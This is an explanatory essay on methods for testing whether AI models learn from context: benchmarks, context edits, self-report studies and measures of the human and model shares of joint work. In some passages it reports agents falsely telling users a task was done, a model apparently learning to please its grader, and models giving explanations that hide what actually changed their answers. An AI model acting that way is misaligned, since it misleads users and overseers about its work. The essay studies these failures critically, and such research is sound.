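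Some of the measures use only the sequence. The slope is that of a straight line fitted to accuracy at positions 1 to 7, and post-warm-up accuracy is the average after leaving out the first few problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest slope, 2.08 percentage points per position. These measures indicate learning only if the problems at position 7 are about as hard as those at position 1.

Dou and colleagues also had each model answer every problem without history or feedback, so the gain from having them can be calculated. OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 54.3% without them to 64.8% with them, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.7% to 46.4%. Five of the nine models did better with history and four did worse, but four of these differences were two percentage points or less and could easily be chance.

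DeepSeek-V3 averaged 41.5% with history and 43.5% without, although its slope was among the steeper ones. Without the memoryless copy for comparison, the slope alone would have made it look like one of the better learners.

The seven problems in a sequence are all different, so reusing answers helps a model little, and GPT-4o's rise from 43.3% to 61.3% on mathematics may reflect better methods. But the feedback was based on the rubrics, so models could also have learned how to score well with this judge. The models tested are all old now, and the mixed results are more useful as a warning about interpreting slopes than as a measure of current models' abilities.

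### Six environments with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues built their tests around things that a model can't know in advance. Each task had to leave plenty of room for improvement at the start, contain hidden structure shared by all its problems, and give the model observations on earlier problems that help with later ones. Two or three experts in each field then checked that the task was realistic and that a system with memory should improve at it.

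| Task | Problems in a run | What earlier problems reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | Which channels exist but are silent for now |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival across five studies |
| Querying an unfamiliar database | 40 | Table names, units and formats |
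| Playing poker against three fixed opponents | 120 | How each opponent bets |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city |

In the database task, a model may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 per question with history and 0.205 without it. Its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205)/(1 − 0.205), or 44%.

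The researchers tested twelve combinations of model and memory system. Some kept the full history in the context. Others used a notepad that the model maintained, a program called Mem0 that retrieved the ten most relevant notes, or a program called ACE that updated a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compacted the conversation as it grew. The table gives the normalised gain, averaged over the six tasks, for the models tested with more than one memory system.

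| Memory | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | not tested | not tested |
| ACE | 8.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Codex or Claude Code | 14.6% | 23.9% | not tested |

Keeping the full history produced the largest gain, 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this outperforms dedicated memory systems, but the results are more mixed. ACE did poorly although it cost the most, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than the full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

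The researchers also ran the memoryless copy too few times. They ran each system five times with history but only once without, and their margins of error don't include the random variation in that single run. On the bug-fixing task, GPT-5.4 without history scored between 8.1 and 10.0 in total, depending on which system it was running in. That spread is larger than four of the five gains they measured for GPT-5.4 on the task.

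A bad memoryless copy can make a bad system look like the best learner. On the disease task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of all twelve systems but also the lowest score. It scored −0.78 with its notes and −1.58 without them, while the same model scored 0.58 without history in the plain setup. It makes sense to read a gain alongside the score itself and to check that the copy differs from the model only in its history.

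### Skills written down by the model

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can turn experience into written skills. They prepared 100 tasks in each of five domains (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics), ordered from easy to hard. Because the tasks got harder, an agent's raw scores could fall even if it was learning. After each task, the agent read an evaluation of its work and could write or revise skill files for later use.

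Three models did better on tasks in sequence than on isolated tasks in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. The average improvement was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting only tasks on which both runs produced a valid output raises the number of improved combinations to 14.

The skill files added little. In a comparison covering two models and three domains, agents scored 0.469 on isolated tasks, 0.585 with history and feedback, and 0.582 with skill files as well. The files helped mostly on tasks with one exact answer, while history alone did better on open-ended ones.

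Some of the improvement seems to come from learning the answer format. On 28 healthcare tasks with a single exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% correct, with or without skill files. It may have learned how to write answers that the grading program would accept, as models apparently did in de Wynter's maze task, since it is unlikely to have learned that much medicine. Guan and colleagues suspect something similar on open-ended tasks, where agents may have adapted to earlier feedback without acquiring a reusable skill.

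The files support this reading. In one file for medical questions, Claude Opus 4.7 recorded a fact about the test (some turns get cut off, so the output file should be saved before doing anything else) and facts about medicine (vaccination schedules for several countries). Another file, by GPT-5.3-Codex, is closer to a strategy: before answering a question about a company's accounts, work out exactly which quantity is needed, collect candidate values from the table and the text, and check the units.

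These agents had scaffolding even though nobody steered them in conversation. The researchers ordered the tasks to make earlier ones useful for later ones, and after each task they instructed the agent, in a fixed prompt, to extract general methods and avoid memorising solutions.

### Facts about one database, or a way to explore any database

In *Continual Learning Bench*, the database stores electronics prices in whole cents and other prices in dollars. Knowing this helps only for the rest of the run. A strategy for exploring an unfamiliar database would be to list the tables, look at a few rows of each, and check the units before calculating anything. Knowing the units and having the strategy both reduce the number of queries, so we can't tell them apart from the gain on one database.

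The admission criteria favour tasks that test learning facts over those that test learning strategies. A task qualifies only if its hidden structure is specific to that task and the model couldn't have known it from training, which rules out most general strategies. The number-guessing games of Mittal and colleagues also favour facts, because a model could do well by remembering earlier targets.

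Moving the model to a second unfamiliar database with different conventions would separate the two. Facts about the first database would no longer help, so any remaining gain would have to come from a better way of exploring or from familiarity with the test format. The bug-fixing task comes close to this because it switches to a different project after nine bugs. After the switch, a model that has learned only where the first project's files are has to start over, while one that has learned how to navigate a project should still outperform its memoryless copy.

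Asawa and colleagues separately report the gain on the first problem after each such switch, which they call stability. GPT-5.4 with full history had almost none, and neither did ACE. Most of their gain therefore came while conditions stayed the same, as expected if they had mainly learned facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability, but some switches leave many facts unchanged, which weakens this result as evidence of strategy learning. When the database changes after question 20, for example, electronics products get a new price column, but many other tables stay the same.

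*EvaLearn* is better at ruling out remembered facts as the cause of improvement, since its problems share few facts. It would need a second judge with different preferences to rule out the possibility that the model learned the first judge's preferences. *ContinualSkillBench* would need a final batch of tasks with a new output format to rule out the possibility that the model learned the old format.

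### When the facts change

An even sharper test is to make the learned facts false. In *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents used a simple calendar, task list or mail program. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, the calendar's field for participants was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. An agent first completed a task successfully, then got a similar one, either on the same version or after a silent switch to the other. The program accepted outdated requests without returning an error and ignored the parts it didn't recognise. The table gives the success rates on the final task for six models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

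| Documentation available | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

With incomplete documentation, experience raised performance by 37 points if nothing had changed and lowered it by 40 points if something had. The agents had learned equally well in both cases. With complete documentation, agents without experience nearly always succeeded, so experience could help only a little, but it could still do a lot of harm.

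Experienced agents failed mainly because they stopped checking. At most 6% searched the documentation before acting, and many wrote "attendees" even when the current definition in front of them listed "guests". They nearly always told the user the job was done. Success with out-of-date experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

Telling agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when included in the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the standing instructions. In the latter case, agents followed the instruction on the earlier task but not on the final one. When the documentation was incomplete, the instruction barely helped in either place because the documentation didn't contain the answer. Telling agents to look at what the program had stored raised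 success to 91% when the documentation was complete and 69% when it was incomplete, but took more than twice as many model calls.

Checking the stored result is a strategy that still works when the facts have changed. Agents that used the old format and then checked the result corrected it in 94 of 97 runs. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that included this check, the share of agents that checked their final task rose from 30% to 84%, and success rose from 46% to 88%.

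So the agents picked up a procedure from a single example and used it on a new task without a reminder, even though the example's facts were out of date. This is better evidence of strategy learning than most of the gains above, but the researchers wrote the example. Similarly, if the mathematician had worked through a proof and then tested it on a small case, the model might test its next proof the same way, and the transcript would show that the mathematician did it first.

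The programs in these experiments were small and artificial, and each change affected only one detail. Real changes often produce error messages, which would give an agent a reason to check.

### Wrong lessons, early mistakes and long conversations

Experience can also hurt performance when nothing has changed, if the model learns the wrong lesson. In the sales task of *Continual Learning Bench*, one agent decided from a single result that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and forecast almost no growth for five years. A year later it decided it had underestimated them, and forecast growth of about 16% a year. At poker, five of the twelve systems won less with history than without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands, while its memoryless copy won 317.

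A model's own early answers can also mislead it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took complete instructions, such as a word problem about the profit on a house, and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received everything in one message, even though the simulation counted the best answer a model gave along the way.

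Each conversation was run ten times to see what had changed. Performance in the best runs fell by only 15%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a solution too early, and keep relying on it after the user gave information showing it was wrong.

Newer models still have this problem, though the size of the drop varies more. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team repeated the test with current models and found an average drop of 33%, with losses of only 10% to 20% for some models on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that could search for documents, and at least one kept nearly all of its accuracy. Some of the others did worse as soon as the question was broken into clues, so not all of the loss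 comes from the conversation itself.

The model's earlier replies seem to account for only a small part of it on average. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 2,973 such conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged." Final scores rose by only 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale, although in some failed conversations replacing a single reply was enough to produce a correct answer.

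These experiments all spread one task over several messages, which resembles how the mathematician and the model discussed each problem more than how they moved from one problem to the next. Adding requirements to finished work also causes problems. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations on 542 programming tasks. In 40% to 73% of the programs, depending on the model, something that had worked stopped working, and later turns rarely fixed it.

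### How a flat curve can hide learning

Suppose the habit of trying small cases raises the model's chance of solving problem 5 by 20 percentage points, while two failed proofs and 50 turns of discussion lower it by the same amount. The mathematician would see no improvement over the memoryless copy, even though the model had learned a useful strategy and was using it.

A third run can reveal this. The model writes down what it has learned, and the mathematician gives a fresh copy only that note and problem 5. If the copy with the note does better than the copy without it, the long conversation contained a useful lesson, but the rest of the conversation was hindering the model. Laban's team recommends a similar approach to ordinary users whose conversations have gone wrong, which is to have the model summarise all the requests and then start a new chat from the summary. For the test, though,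 the model must write the note without help, because a mathematician who edits it could easily add something that only the mathematician had learned.

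## Editing the context to find what the model relies on

Comparing the model with a memoryless copy can't show which part of the conversation helped, because the copy lacks all of it. To test whether the remark about small cases helped, the mathematician could delete only that remark from a saved transcript and run the model on new problems. This is a context edit, an experiment that removes, replaces or shuffles part of the context and measures the change in behaviour.

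If the remark helps because of its advice, deleting it should lower success only on problems where that advice is useful. Suppose that on problems where small cases help, the model succeeds 80% of the time with the remark in its context and 50% without it. On problems where small cases are useless, it succeeds 60% of the time either way. That would be good evidence that the model relies on the advice. If success instead fell by 30 points on both kinds of problem, the edit probably damaged the context in some general way, perhaps because later messages refer to the deleted remark.

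### Six ways to edit a note

Suppose the context contains the note "Check small cases before attempting a proof" under the heading "Lessons from earlier problems." Deleting the note removes the advice, but it also removes the heading and shortens the context, while other edits change less.

| Edit | What the model reads instead | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | No heading and no note | Whether the notes section helps at all |
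| Empty | The heading with nothing under it | Whether the heading alone is enough |
| Filler | The heading, then meaningless symbols | Whether any block of text is enough |
| Irrelevant replacement | The heading, then readable text about something else | Whether any readable text is enough |
| Corrupt | The note with key words altered | Whether the exact meaning matters |
| Shuffle | The same steps in random order | Whether the order matters |

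Shuffling makes more sense for a record of past work than for a list of tips. The filler edit is especially useful because it splits the benefit of a note into two parts. If s is the success rate, then

s(note) − s(nothing) = [s(filler) − s(nothing)] + [s(note) − s(filler)].

The first bracket is the effect of having some text under a heading, and the second is the effect of what the note says. If the model solves 60% of problems with the note, 58% with filler and 50% with nothing, the note's advice accounts for only two of the ten percentage points gained.

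One replacement is rarely enough. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026), which tests models that work with video, points out that a wrong memory can differ from the right one both in its specific content and in how well it fits the general situation. The remedy is to make several replacements, each removing a little more of the original. The mathematician could first replace the advice about small cases with another tip about families of sets, then with a tip about cooking, and then with symbols.

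Results can also change after an edit that should make no difference. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), robots had to remember a colour. Swapping the stored fact for a different one changed 14.2% of outcomes, but swapping in another record of the same fact changed 13.1%, and altering a stored number by the smallest possible amount changed 11.9%. The 14.2% is therefore weak evidence that the robots used the fact. Language models' replies usually vary randomly between runs, so an edit is informative only if it changes the results more than rerunning the unedited context does.

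### Raw records and condensed lessons

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied these edits to four systems that collect experience while the model's weights stay fixed. The experiments used 13 models and nine environments, including simulated websites, household tasks and science questions. Most of the systems store both raw records, which are step-by-step logs of successful tasks, and condensed lessons, which are short pieces of advice drawn from logs of successes and failures.

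The agents relied heavily on raw records and only weakly on condensed lessons. In one system, several agents running Qwen3-235B shared a memory and completed 78.4% of household tasks. When the researchers replaced the system's reference records with records of unrelated tasks, the success rate fell to 47.8%. When they replaced its lessons with filler, the rate was 77.6%. The stronger GPT-5.2 behaved similarly. Shuffling the steps in the records it had collected cut its success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%, while edits to its lessons had small and inconsistent effects.

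The comparison is slightly biased against the lessons, because some edits damaged the records more. In the paper's example of an irrelevant record, the question is where someone's father was born, but the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". A model might do badly after reading this because it imitates the record. In the example of a corrupted lesson, error markers replace a few words, but the advice to look up an exact name is still readable, so a model that behaves as before may still be using it. Replacing the lessons with filler or irrelevant text is a better test, and those edits also had little effect.

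### When filler works as well as advice

The lessons might have seemed unimportant only because the agents could get the same information from the raw records. Zhao and colleagues checked this on four groups of website tasks with ReasoningBank, a system that stores lessons but no raw records. Removing the lessons lowered success in every group, but replacing them with irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols barely lowered it and in some cases raised it slightly.

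This resembles a placebo effect. Patients who take an inert pill often report more improvement than patients who take nothing, so drug trials compare the drug with an inert pill. Someone who had only compared ReasoningBank with and without its lessons would have credited what the lessons said with a benefit that symbols provided nearly as well.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents respond to the presence of a text block or to its style. The heading may also contribute. In the paper's example from another of the systems, the heading contains an instruction to use the model's experience from a similar task, and the filler edit leaves that instruction in place.

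Meaningless text can even help a model calculate. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when it had to answer immediately, solved 51% of a set of maths problems with filler and 45% without it. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that filler helps in this way only if it comes after the problem, because a model can't work on a problem it hasn't read yet. Notes usually come before the task, and these agents could reason in writing anyway, so this probably isn't what happened here.

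The lessons' content may also have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Each group had 106 to 187 tasks, so a success rate near 45% has a standard error of four or five points.

Irrelevant notes don't always change a model's behavior. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested whether a stored memory about the user changes which news outlets a model cites. Across six models, a memory about houseplants produced no detectable change in any of five measures, whereas one that identified the user as a Democrat shifted citations to the left compared with the houseplant memory. Two individual models seemed to respond to the houseplant memory, but chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 comparisons (six models on five measures).

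### Thirteen agents on an island

The best evidence that the content of notes can matter comes from agents that worked without human direction. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Each agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, with a body that it moved by typing commands. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. Every hour the software reset the island and the model's context and kept only the agent's own files.

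The agents stacked cubes, drew patterns, invented sports and wrote down what they found. The researchers then gave them four one-hour tasks, and the agents generally outperformed fresh agents with empty files on three of them. To find out which notes were responsible for the advantage, the researchers chose three agents, erased every mention of one item from each agent's files, and compared the edited and intact versions over five runs of each task.

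Agent 2 had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates new cubes. The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two towers of five. With its notes intact, the agent built six towers on average. Without the notes about the rock, it built two, and its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. A general placebo effect can't easily explain this, because the agent still had long files of other notes and lost only the ability that the missing lines described.

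Agent 7 had recorded the false belief that placing cubes on top of one another was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. Erasing this belief made its tallest tower significantly taller.

Agent 1 had discovered and noted that a cube flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. Without this note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the island's highest point. But in a different task it got more objects to that point without the note, apparently because it went back to carrying them, which is slower but more reliable. Averaging over both tasks would have hidden these opposite effects and made the note look unimportant.

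These results come from three selected agents, and comparing five runs with five can reveal only large differences, so "unchanged" means that nothing changed very much. An agent can also rediscover what the researchers erased. One of the fresh agents built two towers, said this was the maximum, then noticed an extra cube beside the rock and worked out where it had come from. It then built at least five towers within the hour.

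### Blank notes and somebody else's notes

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with better controls. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to keep notes in files while it worked on shopping, programming, research questions and machine-learning experiments. During long tasks, the software replaced the model's context, and the model had to continue from its notes.

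Just after the first replacement, the researchers split each run into three copies. One kept its notes, one had its note files emptied, and one received equally long notes from another task of the same kind. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average and swapped notes by 11.5, and both lowered it on all four kinds of task.

The swapped notes were almost as bad as blank ones, which suggests that the model needed the content of its own notes and not just plausible text in the right place. However, part of the 11.5-point drop may come from the model following instructions meant for another task. The model's own notes mainly recorded the state of unfinished work. In a published example, they list the goal of a software repair, the evidence so far, the test results and the next step. Blank notes caused the largest drop, 29.4 points, in shopping, where the model had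 to remember a customer's requirements from one session to the next. The experiment shows that the model relied on facts about the current task, which a model can do without having learned a strategy.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing strategies. It compared useful and harmful versions of reusable skills, with both versions in each pair meant for the same situations. An agent completed 23% of tasks without any skills, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the harmful ones. The test covered only 30 tasks, but the results give no sign that a skill in the context helps regardless of its content.

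### Why the results differ

One difference is how much useful information the notes give the model. "Throwing the rock creates cubes" is specific, and an agent that doesn't know it can't build a third tower. One lesson in the example from Zhao and colleagues is to refine a search that keeps returning the wrong results, which most models would do without advice. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the weak effect to vague lessons.

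They also describe cases in which an agent failed because it followed a lesson. One task was to find the refund due on a cancelled order. A lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent reported the total of the wrong order, $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened the right order and found $365.42. If lessons help on some tasks and mislead on others, removing them can leave the success rate unchanged even though the agent was using them. It would be safer to check whether the agent's steps changed as well as whether it succeeded.

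A note also has little effect when the model can already do the task. Zhao and colleagues tested one model on two sets of questions that require combining facts. With its experience intact, the model scored 62% on the first set and 48% on the second. Under the various edits, it scored 63% to 65% on the first and 43% to 47% on the second. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that written skills help weaker models more consistently. On one group of tasks, the small Gemma 4 E4B gained 14.2 points from the skills and GPT-5.4 gained 3.1. Differences between strong models are harder to explain. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the same memory system raised GPT-5.5's progress score by 0.165 and Claude Opus 4.8's by 0.072, but Claude scored higher overall and may simply have had less room to improve.

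Training matters too. Luo and colleagues rewarded their model for finishing tasks that it could hardly finish without notes. When they excluded the steps that involved its notes from training, its average success rate fell from 54.4% to 21.1%. But the island agents used an unmodified commercial model, and their notes still had large effects. So special training isn't necessary if the notes contain something useful that the model couldn't have known.

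The mathematician's remark falls between these cases. It is specific enough to act on, but every current model can already use the strategy of trying small cases. Deleting the remark might change little because the model would often have tried them anyway. If so, it learned little from the remark.

### What an edit can miss

Long conversations repeat the same ideas. The mathematician suggests trying small cases, the model restates the suggestion, and the proofs of problems 3 and 4 then demonstrate it. If any one of these passages is enough to keep the model trying small cases, someone who deletes them one at a time will see no effect and conclude that none of them matters. Cloos and colleagues avoided this problem by erasing every mention of an item from both of an agent's memory files. Doing the same to a mathematical conversation would remove most of the worked proofs, along with much else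 that the model might be using.

Large edits also produce text that no real conversation would contain. In the shuffled records that Zhao and colleagues used, the statement that an answer is correct can come before the search for that answer. A model may do badly on such text because it is confusing, whether or not the model relied on the original order. Deleting one side of an exchange causes a similar problem, since the model's next reply may thank the mathematician for a suggestion that is no longer there.

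Even a clear result doesn't show where a lesson came from. If the model stops trying small cases when the note disappears, it relied on the note, but the mathematician could have dictated the note or the model could have worked it out alone. On the island, we know the model found the mid-jump throw itself because no human took part and the designers didn't know about the technique. The erasure shows only that agent 1 was using it. Separating the two sources in a real conversation requires editing the user's messages and the model's replies differently.

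### Asking the model instead

Models are unreliable about what influenced them, so we can't rely on asking a model what it learned, though that would be much easier than editing its context. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the written reasoning of three models before they answered. For example, when a model was asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the inserted text said that it should avoid Einstein. Over 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of normal answers and in 7% to 44% of answers after the insertion.

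The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. The models acknowledged the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of their replies when it was hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was a reasonable-sounding objection. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. A model that can't or won't name the sentence that changed its answer can't be relied on to identify which of 60 turns improved its proofs.

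Other studies support this. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour are largely generic. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, scoring 0.35 against 0.24. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models' reports about themselves changed when a tool's description promised relief, even though that wording was irrelevant to the task. Gemini's and Grok's reports still changed when the models were told to go by task outcomes alone. If the mathematician writes "I think you've got the hang of this" and the model replies enthusiastically about its new insight, the reply may reflect little more than the mathematician's sentence.

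A model's failure to mention something is also poor evidence that it doesn't rely on it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model whose training raised its compliance with a set of rules from 4% to 90% while making it worse at stating them. That training changed the model's weights, not its context, but the result shows that a model can do something reliably without being able to report it.

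Agent 10, one of the island agents, made a claim that looked sincere but was false. It recorded that it had "cracked" juggling two cubes, with ten perfect catches out of ten, and built a monument to mark this. Later that hour, while checking a run of fifty catches, it noticed that the times were too short. It had been grabbing the cubes again before they flew anywhere. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

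When a model says it has learned something, that statement becomes part of its context and can affect what it does next. If the model writes "I should always check small cases first" after problem 2, the sentence may describe a habit it already has, or it may be the reminder that makes the model check small cases on problem 3. The mathematician can test this by deleting that sentence and its repetitions as well, then counting how often the model still starts with small cases.

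## Measures of the human and the model contribution

Deleting one remark from a transcript measures what that remark contributed. Similarly, removing the mathematician or the model from the collaboration measures that partner's overall contribution. Suppose the model alone solves 10% of a certain kind of problem, the mathematician alone solves 5% in the same time, and the two together solve 80%.

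The pair solves 80% of the problems. Success falls to 5% without the model, a loss of 75 percentage points, and to 10% without the mathematician, a loss of 70. The losses sum to 145 points, more than the pair's 80%, because most of the successes needed both partners and are counted in both losses. Someone who wants to praise either partner can therefore truthfully say that most of the success depended on that partner.

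### Dividing the 80 points

In 1953 the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint result into shares that add up. Imagine the partners joining one at a time, credit each with the improvement that follows, and average over every possible order. If the model joins first, it adds 10 points and the mathematician then adds 70. If the mathematician joins first, they add 5 points and the model adds 75. The Shapley values are therefore

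model: (10 + 75)/2 = 42.5 points,
mathematician: (5 + 70)/2 = 37.5 points.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies these four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two contributors who would add the same amount to every possible group get equal shares.
- A contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If two batches of problems have separate scores, a contributor's shares of the two batches add up to their share of the combined score.

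With only two partners, the second condition largely determines the result. Their joint solve rate is 65 points higher than the sum of their separate rates (80 − 10 − 5), and the rule splits those points equally, so each partner gets their solo rate plus 32.5. The results, 42.5 and 37.5, are close mainly because the rule assumes an equal split is fair, and nothing that happened in the conversation could have changed that.

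The split also depends on who counts as a contributor. If a colleague's proof-checking program had been just as indispensable to those 65 points, the mathematician, the model and the program would each get a third of them. If we instead listed the mathematician's hints and checking as separate contributors, both indispensable, the mathematician would get two thirds.

The Shapley value can't be used to tell whether the mathematician or the model learned. Suppose the pair solved 40% of problems in the morning and 80% in the evening, while both solo rates stayed the same. The model's share rises from 22.5 to 42.5 percentage points and the mathematician's from 17.5 to 37.5, so each gains exactly 20. The shares would change in the same way whether the mathematician had learned to write better messages or the model had learned to make better use of them.

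A change in the model's solo rate would be more informative, but "the model alone" can mean either a copy with no memory of the conversation or a model that continues from the saved conversation, with the mathematician's advice still in its context. The gap between those two rates can be large even if the mathematician supplied every useful idea in the conversation.

### Skill at working with a model

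The success rate of a human-AI pair also varies with the person. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others while talking to GPT-4o or to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People got 55.5% right alone, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by an estimated 16.

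A gain of 24 points would put the pairs with GPT-4o near 80%, only 8 or 9 points above GPT-4o alone. The losses from removing each partner would then sum to about 33 points, far less than the pairs' score of about 80, because either partner could have answered many of the questions alone. Remove-one losses therefore understate the partners' contributions when both can answer the same questions, although they overstate them when the partners need each other.

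In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) uses "augmentation" for a human-AI pair that does better than the human alone, and "synergy" for a pair that does better than either member alone. Synergy is uncommon. King describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairs, on average, did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions the model couldn't solve alone, which is evidence that their pairs did more than pass on the model's answers. As a check, they applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which people received written AI advice but couldn't reply to it. In that experiment, people with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

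They also estimated each person's ability to work alone separately from their ability to work with a model. The correlation between the two was at most 0.64, in the group with the most solo answers, so solo ability left at least 38% of the variation in collaborative ability unexplained. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the model had or needed collaborated better but did no better alone. The quality of the model's replies also varied with how much of this awareness the same person showed from message to message.

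These results are only correlations, from old models and short questions, but they make it more plausible that the afternoon went well partly because the mathematician had got better at working with the model.

### Swapping one role at a time

A measure that treats each partner as present or absent for the whole day can't tell finding a good method from applying it. Mittal and colleagues, who built the number-guessing games and the other games in LatentGym, separate the two with a hand-off. One agent plays tasks 1 to K. A second agent receives the complete record of those tasks and plays the remaining ones, up to task N. If rᵢ is the reward on task i, the pair's score is the reward after the switch,

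R_tail(A → B) = r_(K+1) + … + r_N,

where A explores, meaning that it gathers the experience, and B exploits, meaning that it acts on it. To compare A and B as explorers, the experimenter has each of them hand over to the same agent C:

ExploreGain_C(B vs. A) = R_tail(B → C) − R_tail(A → C).

To compare them as exploiters, the experimenter gives both of them a record made by C:

ExploitGain_C(B vs. A) = R_tail(C → B) − R_tail(C → A).

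The researchers used both A and B as C, in case the choice affected the result. On number guessing, they compared the model trained on whole series with the one trained on single games. Using the series-trained model as explorer raised the later reward by 0.7% to 17.4%, depending on the switch point and on C. Using it as exploiter raised the reward by 13% to 30%. The gain from exploitation was larger in all eight comparisons, but only by about a third when the switch came after game 8.

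The same design could compare a person with a model. Suppose the person or the model works on three problems, and then either one gets the written record and works on ten more. These numbers are invented.

| Explores | Exploits | Later problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Model | 7 |
| Model | Model | 3 |
| Mathematician | Mathematician | 5 |
| Model | Mathematician | 4 |

The mathematician is the better explorer by four problems when the model finishes the work (7 − 3), but by only one when a mathematician finishes it (5 − 4). The model is the better exploiter by two problems when given the mathematician's record (7 − 5), but is worse by one when given its own (3 − 4). The mathematician probably found a good approach, which the model then applied more reliably than the mathematician could. If the third row had stayed at 5 and the last had been 8, the model's attempts would have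 contained something valuable that the model failed to use, perhaps a promising idea in the middle of a failed proof.

This experiment is harder to run than LatentGym's because it involves people. A mathematician can't forget one record before reading another, so each row that includes a person needs a different person or different problems, and Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that people will differ a lot. A mathematician who continues from their own record also remembers things they never wrote down. The experiment also needs a run with no record, because an explorer can look better than its rival merely by leaving a less confusing transcript.

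### Estimating what a person would have done alone

Experiments in which people work without the model are expensive. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, have a language model estimate the missing half of the comparison. Software records a person's screen, clicks and keystrokes and divides the work into n steps. GPT-5.2 then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps that an average person would have taken without AI, which makes a longer workflow of m steps. The score is the fraction of steps saved,

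(m − n)/m.

If a person took ten steps, two of them with AI, and each of those two would have taken six steps without it, then m is 8 + 12 = 20 and the score is 50%.

The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group. The one-hour group averaged 0.451 and the four-hour group averaged 0.308 (p = 0.018). Self-reported mental load did not differ between the groups, and the share of AI-generated code differed less clearly (p = 0.072).

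However, the groups also differed in the percentage of the work made up of AI-assisted steps, which was 16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). This percentage is much simpler and doesn't require imagining any human-only steps, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the imagined steps make the measure more accurate.

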